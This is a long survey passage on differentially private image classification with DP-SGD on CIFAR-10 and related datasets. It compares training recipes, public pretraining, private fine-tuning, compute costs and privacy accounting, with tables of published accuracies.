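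In *In-distribution Public Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Park, Choi and Lee (2024) apply Ganesh and colleagues' idea to a stronger network, a 16-layer Wide-ResNet. They draw their 2,000 public images from the 50,000 training images, which leaves the official test set untouched. At ε = 2, pretraining on the public images raised accuracy from 64.0% to 68.1%. This gain agrees with the basin hypothesis, but De and colleagues' network pretrained on ImageNet reached 95.4% at the same ε. Either 2,000 images are too few to guide training to a good basin, or reaching one is only a small part of the benefit of large-scale pretraining.

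Park and colleagues also measured curvature after pretraining on synthetic images made from the 2,000 public ones. On the private images, the trace of the Hessian (the total curvature) was −2,528. A negative trace means that the surface curved downwards in some directions, so private training did not begin in a convex region. The hypothesis describes the second phase as effectively convex, and Ganesh and colleagues suggest that methods designed for convex problems might therefore work better for private fine-tuning. The negative trace is a reason to doubt that the second phase is effectively convex, at least for this network. When Park and colleagues used a pretraining method that seeks flat regions, the largest curvature on the private images fell by about half and the final accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.5%, which is modest support for the curvature explanation.

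A more direct test of whether private networks get stuck would be to train one privately from scratch, then continue without noise on the same 50,000 images. If its accuracy rose to that of an ordinary network, it was undertrained rather than stuck. If its accuracy stayed well below that at every reasonable learning rate, noise had probably led it into a region that was hard to leave. Ganesh and colleagues' runs with public training at the end come closest to this test, but they used only 2,000 or 20,000 public images, so low accuracy could reflect either a bad region or too little data for the noise-free training.

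## What improves private training without public images, and what it costs

De and colleagues built their recipe for training from scratch by adding one change at a time to a 40-layer Wide-ResNet. They trained it at ε = 8 on 45,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, kept the other 5,000 for validation, and retuned the learning rate and noise multiplier after each change. The table gives medians of five runs.

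| Change, added to those above it | Validation accuracy | Training accuracy | Validation gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: no normalization, batches of 256 | 50.8% | 51.2% | |
| Group normalization | 66.3% | 67.9% | 15.5 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | 73.4% | 3.7 |
| Weight standardization | 71.2% | 74.7% | 1.2 |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% | 79.4% | 7.2 |
| Averaged weights | 79.7% | 81.5% | 1.3 |

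Training accuracy is never more than 3.5 points above validation accuracy, so the main problem is that the network underfits its training images rather than memorizing them. De and colleagues therefore left out the usual methods for preventing overfitting. Weight decay and dropout lowered both accuracies.

Group normalization improves the signal without changing the noise. Without normalization, values can grow or shrink as they pass through 40 layers, which makes the gradients less useful. The gain is large partly because the baseline without normalization is so poor. Earlier private networks already used group normalization, along with large batches, which reduce the noise on each weight.

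Weight standardization subtracts the mean from the weights feeding each output of a convolutional layer and divides the result by their standard deviation. This keeps the scale of the layer's output the same even if noise makes the weights grow. Its gain of 1.2 points is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs.

Klause and colleagues point out that without its last two changes, the altered copies and the averaged weights, the recipe is about as accurate as their own nine-layer network. Most of the improvement on earlier work therefore came from those two changes.

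### Several copies of one image

In ordinary training, developers crop and flip each image at random so that the network rarely sees the same picture twice. When De and colleagues did this in private training, with one altered copy per image, both training and validation accuracy fell. They think the alterations make the gradients more variable, so the network needs more steps than the privacy budget allows.

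Their solution is to make K altered copies of each image, average the K gradients, and clip the average. Image i then contributes

clip((gᵢ₁ + … + gᵢ_K)/K)

where gᵢⱼ is the gradient of its copy j and "clip" is the usual clipping step.

Suppose C = 1 and an image has two copies, with gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their average is (3, 0), which clipping shortens to (1, 0). Removing the image from the training set changes the batch total by at most 1, however many copies there are, so the usual amount of noise is enough. If the algorithm instead clipped each copy's gradient separately and added both to the total, removing the image could change the total by up to 2. With 16 copies, the change could reach 16, and the noise would have to be 16 times as large for the same ε.

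A third option is to clip each copy's gradient and then average. This is equally private, because an average of vectors no longer than 1 is also no longer than 1. But here it gives (0.6, 0), which is 40% shorter than the result of averaging first, with the same noise. Averaging first cancels the parts of the gradients that differ between copies, so the shared part can take up the full length that clipping allows.

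De and colleagues also checked the privacy claim with an attack. They trained many small networks on 100 handwritten digits at ε = 1, with and without one extra image, and measured how well an attacker could tell the two groups apart. Using 16 copies per image barely changed the result. The attack exposed no programming errors, though an attack can't prove that a method is private.

On a 16-layer network, accuracy kept rising as the number of copies went from 2 to 32. But the benefit shrinks as the privacy budget tightens. When Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the experiment with a 16-layer network, the copies added 6.1 points at ε = 8, 3.3 at ε = 1 and 0.2 at ε = 0.1, the last of which is well within the variation between runs.

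### Averaging the weights

The last change is to publish a running average of the weights from training instead of the final weights. Averaging reduces the noise that has already reached the weights, and it uses no privacy budget because the DP-SGD guarantee already covers every intermediate set of weights.

At step t, De and colleagues update a running average of the model's weights by multiplying it by d and adding 1 − d times the current weights, where d is the smaller of 0.9999 and (1 + t)/(10 + t). Their CIFAR-10 runs from scratch lasted at most 2,468 steps, so d never reached 0.9999. By this formula, about 87% of the final average comes from the last fifth of training.

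Shejwalkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) found in *Recycling Scraps* that averaging raised the 16-layer network's test accuracy from 52.8% to 56.0% at ε = 1 and from 77.2% to 79.2% at ε = 8. It also cut the variation between runs to about a third.

They then used averages during training as well. After an initial period, their method replaces the current weights with the average of the last few sets and takes the next noisy step from there. This reached 57.5% accuracy at ε = 1 and 80.0% at ε = 8, the best of the averaging methods they compared.

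### ScaleNorm

Each block in a residual network sends its input along two paths. One applies convolutions and normalization, the other leaves the input unchanged, and the block adds the results. Klause and colleagues noticed that the values on the two paths have different scales. In one of their networks, the sums leaving a block had a mean of 0.72 and were mostly positive. Their method, ScaleNorm, adds a normalization layer after the addition, which brings the mean back to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

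This layer added 1.25 points to De and colleagues' recipe in the 16-layer network that holds the record at ε = 8, but only 0.4 to 0.6 points in the nine-layer network at three privacy budgets. Klause and colleagues describe the benefit as much larger under DP-SGD than in ordinary training, but the nine-layer network gained 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 without privacy, about as much as with it. Their claim has stronger support on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the gain was 1.0 to 2.1 points.

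After training, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of the loss surface's curvature, was 6,637 with ScaleNorm and 9,046 without it. The harm from noise grows with the trace, so lower curvature could explain some of the gain.

Bao and Bindschaedler could only partly confirm ScaleNorm's benefit. In their tests, it raised a plain 16-layer network's accuracy from 71.7% to 72.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. When they added it to a network that already used altered copies, a combination close to the one behind the 82.5% record, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 77.4%. Their software also gave lower accuracy than De and colleagues' original, so the test doesn't refute the record, but it makes ScaleNorm's contribution less certain.

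### What the recipe costs to run

The next table gives the settings De and colleagues used for their final test results, along with the number of passes over the data and the total number of gradients, both calculated from those settings. The gradient total counts each altered copy of an image separately.

| Network | ε | σ | Updates | Passes over the data | Gradients (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
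| 16 layers | 1 | 10 | 875 | 72 | 57 |
| 16 layers | 2 | 6 | 1,125 | 92 | 74 |
| 16 layers | 4 | 4 | 1,687 | 138 | 111 |
| 16 layers | 8 | 3 | 2,468 | 202 | 162 |
| 40 layers | 1 | 40 | 906 | 297 | 475 |
| 40 layers | 2 | 24 | 1,156 | 379 | 606 |
| 40 layers | 4 | 16 | 1,765 | 578 | 925 |
| 40 layers | 8 | 9.4 | 2,000 | 655 | 1,049 |

The 40-layer network used batches of 16,384 images with 32 copies of each, so each update required 524,288 gradients. De and colleagues also trained this type of network without privacy on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images, using 100,000 updates with batches of 128, or 12.8 million gradients. The private run at ε = 8 used one-fiftieth as many updates but 82 times as many gradients.

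The extra computation brings diminishing returns. At ε = 8, the 40-layer network needed 6.5 times as many gradients as the 16-layer one and was 1.9 points more accurate. At ε = 1, it needed 8.3 times as many and was slightly less accurate.

The computation needed for training depends partly on batch size. With small batches, the best number of passes over the data stays roughly constant. Once batches are large, the best number of updates stops falling, so doubling the batch size doubles the number of passes. De and colleagues advise developers with limited computing power to use batches of about 2,048.

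Each private gradient also takes longer to compute. De and colleagues measured a roughly ninefold slowdown for a 50-layer network with batches of 1,024. On a single A100 GPU, Bao and Bindschaedler found that DP-SGD took 90.6 seconds, 8.5 times as long as the 10.6 seconds ordinary training took for the same number of passes. Adding the altered copies made it 94 times as long. At that rate, the 16-layer network's 202 passes at ε = 8 would take as long as about 19,000 ordinary passes.

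Klause and colleagues' nine-layer network trained in 22 minutes on one GPU and reached 71.8% accuracy at ε = 7.42. Their 16-layer network with the full recipe took 963 minutes on two GPUs to reach 82.5% at ε = 8. The extra 10.7 points required about 88 times as much GPU time and a slightly looser privacy guarantee.

Tuning multiplies the training time and weakens the privacy guarantee. Shejwalkar and colleagues count 72 combinations of settings in the search that De and colleagues used. Trying all 72 at 963 minutes each would take 48 days on Klause and colleagues' machine. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a search of this size, done with a private selection method, would raise ε from 1 to 2.62 or from 8 to 16.08. Their estimate is for a single release of a result with Gaussian noise, not a full DP-SGD run, so it is only a rough guide.

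### Faster implementations

Memory is one reason DP-SGD is slow. A gradient for the 40-layer network's 9 million weights takes about 36 megabytes at standard precision, so storing one for each of 16,384 images would take about 590 gigabytes. De and colleagues avoid this by splitting each batch into smaller pieces and adding up the clipped gradients as they go.

Later software also reduces the work. Bao and Bindschaedler describe an implementation by Subramani and colleagues that compiles the whole training step in advance and runs up to 50 times as fast as the best alternative. Ghost clipping finds the length of each example's gradient without building the gradient. In a fully connected layer, that gradient is a matrix formed by multiplying the layer's input vector by an error vector, and its length is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs,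 the program needs 2,000 numbers per example rather than a million.

Ghost clipping works as follows.

1. Run the network backwards once to find the length of each example's gradient.
2. Work out how much clipping would shrink each gradient, and multiply that example's loss by the same factor.
3. Run the network backwards again on the weighted losses, which gives the sum of the clipped gradients directly.

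Bu and colleagues later developed a version called book-keeping, which saves intermediate results from step 1 to avoid the second backward run. They report speeds close to those of ordinary training.

When Bao and Bindschaedler fine-tuned a vision transformer, a form of ghost clipping was slower than a recent version of the standard Opacus library. Ghost clipping took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training, while Opacus took 1.5 times as long. With any of these techniques, the network still has to process all 32 altered versions of each image.

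### Pretraining on images from random processes

The methods described so far all start from random weights. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* keeps De and colleagues' recipe but starts from weights pretrained on artificial images to capture general visual patterns. Its method, DP-RandP, has three phases.

1. Generate images with an untrained image generator, whose random weights produce textures and shapes but no recognizable objects. Train the network, without labels or noise, to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images.
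2. Freeze these features, and use a small part of the privacy budget to train a linear classifier on the CIFAR-10 images with DP-SGD.
3. Use the rest of the budget to train all the weights with DP-SGD.

Phase 1 uses no privacy budget because it involves no private images. Phase 2 is included because a randomly initialized classifier would send misleading gradients back through the network, and noise could then damage the new features before the classifier had learned anything. A linear classifier also has few weights and learns quickly.

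The table compares test accuracy for the same 16-layer network.

| ε | From random weights | Phases 1 and 3 | All three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 69.0% | 72.3% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 75.3% | 77.3% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 81.9% |
| 6 | 77.0% | 82.9% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% |

At ε = 1, the method beat the best earlier result without real public images, 60.6%, by nearly 12 points. Most of its advantage over random weights comes from the artificial images. Tang and colleagues found that these images help far more when training adds noise. Starting from the pretrained weights raised accuracy by about 12 points at ε = 1 but by less than 3 without noise.

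Phase 2 adds 3.3 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 1 and 0.8 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, accuracy was stable when phase 2 received anywhere from 10% to 40% of the budget. Stopping after phase 2 works well only under very strict privacy. The linear classifier alone reached 57.1% at ε = 0.1, about what De and colleagues' network reached at ε = 1, but it reached only 74.1% even without noise.

The additional computing time is modest. Phase 1 took 16 hours, but the resulting network can also be used for CIFAR-100. Phase 2 took 12 minutes, and phase 3 took 5.5 hours at ε = 1. On ImageNet, Tang and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on features learned from artificial images. It reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8 after a little over five hours on one GPU. Sander and colleagues reached about the same accuracy, 39.2%, in four days on 32 GPUs.

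Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced DP-RandP's CIFAR-10 result at ε = 1, getting 72.5% accuracy. When they replaced the artificial images with EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs, they got 70.8%. Real photographs that look nothing like the private images are therefore not necessarily better than random textures. ImageNet photographs do resemble CIFAR-10 images, and De and colleagues' network pretrained on them still scores 22.4 points higher than DP-RandP at ε = 1 and 11.4 points higher at ε = 8.

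### Which gains hold up elsewhere

Seven of the 11 methods that Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced kept their full gains in new settings: large batches, a change in the order of layers, De and colleagues' altered copies, *DP-Mix*, ScatterNet features, DP-RandP, and Luo and colleagues' method of fine-tuning a small subset of a pretrained network's weights. *DP-Mix*, which Bao helped to develop, extends De and colleagues' method by blending the altered copies.

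The four that fell short are ScaleNorm, two changes to clipping, and a method that fine-tunes only the first and last layers. One of the clipping changes, ghost clipping, is designed to save memory and time and should produce the same update as ordinary clipping, but its accuracy was 2.3 points lower on one pretrained network. The cause is more likely a difference between programs than the method itself.

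The count of seven is a little generous because it includes Luo and colleagues' method, which did no better than training only the last layer when tested on three datasets its developers had not tried. On Caltech 256, one of the three, the method reached 43% accuracy when updating 1% of the weights, while training only the last layer reached 81%.

Combining methods rarely improved accuracy by the sum of their separate gains. Large batches and altered copies worked well with almost every other method. Changing the order of the activation and normalization layers also helped, but less reliably. At ε = 8, the best of four orders reached 74.1% accuracy, Bao and Bindschaedler's baseline order 71.7%, and the worst 65.7%. At ε = 1, the best order beat that baseline by only 0.2 points. A poor order lowers accuracy at any privacy budget, but improving a reasonable one gains little under strict privacy.

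Searches for networks suited to private training have had limited success. Bao and Bindschaedler list 68.3% accuracy at ε = 3 for an automated search by Cheng and colleagues, and 73.5% at ε = 7 for SmoothNet, which Remerscheid and colleagues built from individually tested components. De and colleagues' standard 40-layer network reached 70.7% at ε = 3 and 78.8% at ε = 6.

Random variation between training runs makes small improvements hard to judge. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same network at ε = 8 with 500 random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights, batches and noise, and accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 68.6%. They then simulated a dishonest researcher who runs one method ten times, reports the best three runs, and compares them with three ordinary runs of the same method. A common rule is to accept an improvement if the two averages differ by more than their combined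 standard deviations. Using this rule led to a false improvement in 357 of 1,000 trials, compared with 153 using a paired t-test.

Private training was only slightly worse in this respect than ordinary training, where the figures were 345 and 141. But choosing a seed also weakens the differential privacy guarantee, which assumes that an attacker can't predict the noise. A seed picked by a known rule makes the noise partly predictable.

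### Optimizers and noise methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods try to make better use of each noisy step. One is Li and colleagues' natural gradient method, which uses estimates of curvature to take longer steps in shallow directions and shorter ones in steep directions. This is a sensible approach if training from scratch falls behind in the shallow directions. Very few public images are enough to estimate the curvature. Li and colleagues report 69.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 public images, and using 5,000 changed the result by less than one point. Using the same images only to pretrain the starting weights gave the smallest benefit per image. With so few images, curvature estimates seem to help more than the features a network could learn from them.

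Another approach is to correlate the noise across steps, so that a later step subtracts part of the noise an earlier one added. DP-SGD instead adds fresh noise at each step. Suppose training has two steps and each image appears in only one of them. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent noise values with variance 1. In DP-SGD, the total noise is z₁ + z₂, with variance 2. If the second step instead adds z₂ − ½z₁, the total is ½z₁ + z₂, with variance 1.25. However, an attacker who sees both steps can use the second to learn something about the noise in the first, so the noise needs a 12% larger standard deviation to give the same protection. This raises the total variance to 1.56, still well below 2.

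*Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) adapts this correlation to the shape of the loss surface, using curvature estimates from TinyImageNet, a public set of small photographs. At ε = 8 it reached 69.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.5% for correlated noise without curvature and 64.0% for DP-SGD. At ε = 5 the figures were 65.8%, 63.3% and 62.2%. Estimating the curvature from CIFAR-10 images instead added at most 0.2 points, so the public images do not need to resemble the private ones. The method's best result is almost ten points below that of De and colleagues' 16-layer network at ε = 8. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the method were combined with their full recipe.

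*When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* proposes a method that updates only the weights selected as most useful. An earlier method, which the paper lists under random selection, was only 1.2 points less accurate at ε = 1 and 0.5 points less accurate at ε = 8. The networks and optimizers differ, so this isn't a controlled test, but it suggests that choosing the weights carefully may improve accuracy little over choosing them at random.

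*DiSK*, which produced the 59.7% result at ε = 0.5, filters the gradients instead. Bao and Bindschaedler describe the method as treating each noisy gradient as an imperfect measurement of a quantity that changes gradually from step to step. A simplified Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, combines each new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones. Like weight averaging, this reduces noise without using more of the privacy budget, but it does so before the noise reaches the weights.

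The much higher figures from Rao and colleagues should be compared separately, because their method aims to protect only the images and not the labels. The closest earlier method they cite, by Monir and Ghinita, also protects only the inputs and reached 79.0% at ε = 4.46. De and colleagues' 40-layer network reached 78.8% at ε = 6 while also protecting the labels.

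## How public pretraining and private fine-tuning are carried out

A developer who has suitable public images can do most of the learning without clipping or noise. The usual procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose public data that resemble the private data.
2. Search the public data for copies of private images and test images, and remove them.
3. Train a network on the public data in the ordinary way.
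4. Replace its output layer with a new one that has one output per private class.
5. Decide which layers to train on the private images, and freeze the rest.
6. Train those layers with DP-SGD.
7. Report ε and δ for step 6, and say that they cover only the private images.

For their main CIFAR-10 results, De and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. They pretrained a 28-layer Wide-ResNet for 240,000 steps with batches of 1,024, or about 193 passes over ImageNet. The network used group normalization from the start because batch normalization can't be used with DP-SGD in the later fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning used 16 altered copies of each image, a clipping norm of 1, batches of 16,384 and a constant learning rate.

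| ε | σ | Private steps | Passes over CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1 | 250 | 82 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 500 | 164 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 1,000 | 328 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 2,000 | 655 |

From random weights, the 40-layer network took 906 steps at ε = 1.

### Removing copies from the public data

A private image that also appears in the public data loses its protection, because step 3 trains on it without noise. The ε from step 6 still describes the private stage correctly, but it does not cover what the network learned from that image in step 3. A test image that appears in the public data can make the measured accuracy too high. CINIC-10 contains all of CIFAR-10, so using it without filtering would cause both problems.

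De and colleagues pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled images, and treated ImageNet as private. In an early version of their experiments, they removed copies of ImageNet's validation images from JFT-300M but mistakenly left copies of its training images, which were the ones that needed protection. They repeated the experiments after removing both, along with near-duplicates, and several results improved. They suspect that the filter also removed low-quality images.

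### What counts towards ε

Let w₀ be the pretrained weights and M(D, w₀) the result of running DP-SGD from them on private data D. Clipping and noise limit each image's influence wherever training starts, so for every fixed w₀ and all neighbouring datasets D and D′,

Pr[M(D, w₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′, w₀) ∈ S] + δ

Pretraining is random, but the starting weights w₀ have the same distribution for D and D′ because pretraining uses neither dataset. Averaging both sides of the privacy inequality over w₀ therefore leaves ε and δ unchanged. For the same reason, starting from random weights adds nothing to ε.

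The argument fails once the private data influence w₀. Suppose a developer downloads ten pretrained networks, fine-tunes each at ε = 1, and publishes the one that does best on private validation images. Adding one image to the private data could change which network is chosen, so the choice reveals something about that image. Publishing all ten models could bring the total privacy loss to as much as ε = 10. Publishing only the chosen model gives a lower ε than that, but generally one above 1.

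Choosing a learning rate, a number of steps or a set of layers in this way has the same effect. Tramèr and Boneh leave this privacy loss out of their figures, as most groups do. They doubt that anyone could account for it fully on CIFAR-10, because even the choice of network and the range of settings to try come from earlier work on the same images. With data that nobody has studied before, a developer could tune on a public dataset without any privacy loss, provided the best settings carry over to the private data.

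Running private images through a frozen network does not increase ε either. Tramèr and Boneh point out that DP-SGD protects the gradients, so images can be processed in any way that treats each one separately.

### Linear probe or full fine-tuning

A linear probe trains only the new output layer. In the 28-layer network, this layer maps 640 features to ten scores, so the probe trains about 6,400 weights, compared with 36.5 million in full fine-tuning. With the settings for ε = 1, the length of the noise vector is 0.1 times the clipping norm when training the probe and 7.8 times the clipping norm when training the whole network.

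In *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search*, Cattan, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022) tried a third option, training only the first and last layers. They otherwise used the same setup as De and colleagues, whose results are in the other two columns of the table.

| Private data | ε | Last layer | First and last layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
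| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.1% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 93.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 94.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 94.2% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 70.3% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 73.9% | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 76.1% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 77.6% | 82.1% | 81.8% |

(For all layers on CIFAR-10, the summary by De and colleagues lists 94.7% at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8, a tenth of a point away from their detailed results.)

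On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning is more accurate than the linear probe at every privacy budget, by 1.7 points at ε = 1 and 2.4 at ε = 8. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, the probe is 2.9 points more accurate at ε = 1 but 4.2 points less accurate at ε = 8. On both datasets, full fine-tuning gains more than the probe from a looser privacy budget.

The first layer has only a few hundred weights, so training it along with the last layer adds almost no noise. Cattan and colleagues hypothesize that this option does well because it keeps the noise vector short while still adjusting both the most general and the most task-specific features. The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, since training only the last layer involves even fewer. Bao and Bindschaedler found that the gain did not fully carry over to new settings, so the choice of layers also has to be tuned,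 which uses some of the privacy budget.

De and colleagues used the same number of private steps for the linear probe and for fine-tuning the whole network, with a learning rate of 4 for the probe and 1 for the whole network. The probe's steps can take much less computation. Without data augmentation, a developer can compute the features of every image once, store them, and train the output layer on the stored copies. De and colleagues did this on ImageNet, which let them use batches of 262,144 images. The probe was also slightly more accurate than full fine-tuning on ImageNet. On Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes, full fine-tuning was 2.5 points more accurate without privacy but only 0.7 points more accurate at ε = 8.

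Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*, analysed the choice in a simplified model. Its network consists of a linear feature extractor followed by a linear output layer, and it predicts a number rather than a class. They describe training as a continuous process with added noise and leave out clipping. After a linear probe has trained for time t, its expected loss is at most

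½(kβ + |Y|²) · e^(−t) + (γ + kσ²)(1 − e^(−t))

Here k is the number of features, β is the variance of the output layer's random starting weights, Y is the list of correct answers, σ is the noise scale, and γ is the lowest loss that any linear layer could reach on the frozen features.

The first part is the initial loss, which shrinks exponentially during training and leaves γ + kσ². More training cannot remove γ because the features are fixed. It also requires more noise at a given ε, which increases kσ². Training a probe should therefore stop soon after the first part is small. Full fine-tuning can reduce γ by improving the features, but it also adds noise to all the weights that produce them. The probe should do better when the features already suit the task or the privacy budget is small.

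Features learned from CIFAR-100 are a practical example of a large γ. Tramèr and Boneh trained a linear classifier on such features without noise and reached 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10. De and colleagues pretrained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned all its layers privately, and reached 84.9% at ε = 2. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but fine-tuning all layers with noise was slightly more accurate than training only a linear classifier without it.

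The two methods can also be combined by training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning all layers. Ke and colleagues took a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and divided ten passes over CIFAR-10 between the two stages. Without noise, accuracy was highest when all ten passes trained the whole network. With noise, the linear probe alone was more accurate than full fine-tuning alone, and combining them was more accurate than either. They report that this pattern generally held across four pairs of public and private datasets and five kinds of network. DP-RandP, the method that pretrains on artificial images, also trains a linear probe before fine-tuning all layers.

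Ke and colleagues found that the probe did better than full fine-tuning, while De and colleagues found the opposite on the same pair of datasets. De and colleagues tuned extensively and made at least 82 passes over the data. In a short run, full fine-tuning may not have time to benefit from training more parameters, so the better choice depends on the training recipe as well as on ε.

### How much the public data matter

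De and colleagues trained the same kind of 40-layer network from three starting points, which shows the effect of the public data while the architecture stays the same. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after private training of all layers.

| ε | Random weights | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.4% | 80.4% | 93.6% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 84.9% | 94.3% |
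| 4 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 95.1% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 89.0% | 95.6% |

CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, as many as CIFAR-10, yet pretraining on it adds 24 points at ε = 1. ImageNet adds another 13 points. But ImageNet has about 25 times as many images, and De and colleagues pretrained on it for longer, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the choice of images from the effect of their number.

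Accuracy also depends on the pretrained network. Tramèr and Boneh reached 80.0% at ε = 2 by training a linear probe on features from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. With the same public data and privacy budget, Abadi and colleagues had reached 67% and Papernot and colleagues 72%. Tramèr and Boneh attribute most of their gain to a better pretrained network. Labels matter less, since they reached 92.7% at the same ε with a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. Bu and colleagues reached 96.7% at ε = 1 with a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

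Accuracy on the public task only partly predicts which network will do best after private fine-tuning. In De and colleagues' experiments, the network that did better on ImageNet always did better after private fine-tuning. *DP-RAFT* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared networks of more varied design and found exceptions. At ε = 0.1, a transformer with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet reached 97.7% on CIFAR-10, while a related one with 87.5% on ImageNet reached 98.7%.

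### The DP-RAFT recipe

The highest of these CIFAR-10 results at ε = 1 is 99.0%, from Panda and colleagues. They trained a linear probe on features from BEiTv2, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

1. Run every private image through the frozen network and store its features.
2. Start the output layer with all its weights at zero.
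3. Compute the gradient for every training image, clip each to length 1, add noise to the sum, and divide by the number of images.
4. Multiply a running total of past noisy gradients by 0.9, add the new one, and move the weights along the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the planned number of steps is complete.
6. Take one more step along the running total. This uses no privacy budget, because it doesn't go back to the images.

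The developer still has to choose the learning rate η and the number of steps T. Panda and colleagues propose making the product r = ηT proportional to ε. A developer can then look for a good r in trials at a small ε, which use little of the privacy budget, and scale it up. If r = 2 worked best at ε = 0.1, the rule would give r = 20 at ε = 1. How r is split between the learning rate and the number of steps matters less. In one test on CIFAR-100, 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.5 gave 70.2% accuracy, and 50 steps at 0.1 gave 71.2%.

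A short calculation gives one reason for the rule. When every step uses all N images, a fixed ε requires σ to grow in proportion to √T/ε. Leaving momentum aside, each step adds noise of size ησ/N to a weight, and T independent steps add up to

η√T · σ/N ∝ ηT/(Nε) = r/(Nε)

If r grows in proportion to ε, the total noise in the weights stays the same, while the gradients can move the weights further. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues' later analysis of DP-SGD also finds that ηT scales in proportion to ε. De and colleagues' fine-tuning settings follow the same rule because they use a constant learning rate and 250 steps per unit of ε.

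Panda and colleagues also explain the benefit of a large r by noting that the class a linear classifier picks depends on the direction of its weights, not their length, so the same amount of noise does less harm when the weights are longer. This is true but can't be the full explanation, because a higher learning rate enlarges the noise as well as the weights.

Components of the recipe were removed one at a time in a setting where the whole recipe reached about 71.7% accuracy. Starting from random weights lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, using an older privacy accountant lowered it by 3.2, and using batches of 4,096 lowered it by 1.5. The newer accountant improves accuracy only because it allows less noise for the same ε.

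At ε = 1, the private probe was as accurate as one trained without noise, and at ε = 0.1 it still reached 98.7%. Much of this accuracy comes from the transformer. With the same recipe, other networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached between 96.9% and 98.3% at ε = 1. Panda and colleagues took their published figures from a grid search over learning rates and numbers of steps, which is more thorough than the rule requires. Privacy reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-100, where the BEiTv2 probe reached 89.8% at ε = 1 and 91.6% without noise.

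### Pretraining for tolerance to noise

Pretraining can also prepare a network for the noise added during private fine-tuning. In *DPAdapter*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues look for weights that still work after a small change. They build on sharpness-aware minimization, the standard method for finding flat regions of the loss surface, and apply it to the public data. After a period of ordinary training, each round works as follows.

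1. Take a large batch of 5,000 public images and find the small change to the weights that raises the loss on them the most.
2. Apply that change.
3. Take a small batch of 50 other public images and compute the ordinary gradient at the changed weights.
4. Update the weights with this gradient, then undo the change from step 2.

The standard method uses the same batch to estimate the worst change and to update the model. Wang and colleagues found that a small batch gives a poor estimate, while a large one makes the updates less effective, so they use a large batch for the estimate and a small one for the updates. They pretrained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD.

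| Pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 72.1% |
| Sharpness-aware, one batch | 62.2% | 76.5% |
| Sharpness-aware, two batches | 64.2% | 77.5% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary pretraining comes from the existing method. The second batch adds 2 points at ε = 1 and 1 point at ε = 4. Stronger perturbations during pretraining lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 but raised it on the private task, up to a limit. This is consistent with the curvature-based explanation of noise.

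All the accuracies in this experiment are low. With the same public and private datasets, De and colleagues reached 80.4% at ε = 1 using a larger network, much larger batches and ordinary pretraining. The table does not show how much noise-tolerant pretraining would improve that stronger recipe.

### Small public samples from the private source

Sometimes a few examples from the private source are public, perhaps because some people have agreed to share their data. Experiments on CIFAR-10 simulate this by treating 2,000 of the 50,000 training images (4%) as public. Those images have no privacy protection, and ε applies only to the other 48,000.

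Ganesh and colleagues summarize the results Nasr and colleagues obtained at ε = 2 with a sample of 2,000 public images. Pretraining on the sample raised accuracy from 64.9% to 72.0%. All other uses of the sample together, including adding public images to the private batches and using public gradients to improve clipping, added 2.8 points. The 7.1-point gain from pretraining probably includes more than plain pretraining, however, because Park and colleagues list the same 72.0% for pretraining on artificial images that Nasr and colleagues had generated from the sample. Pretraining on the 2,000 real images alone raised accuracy by only 4.1 points.

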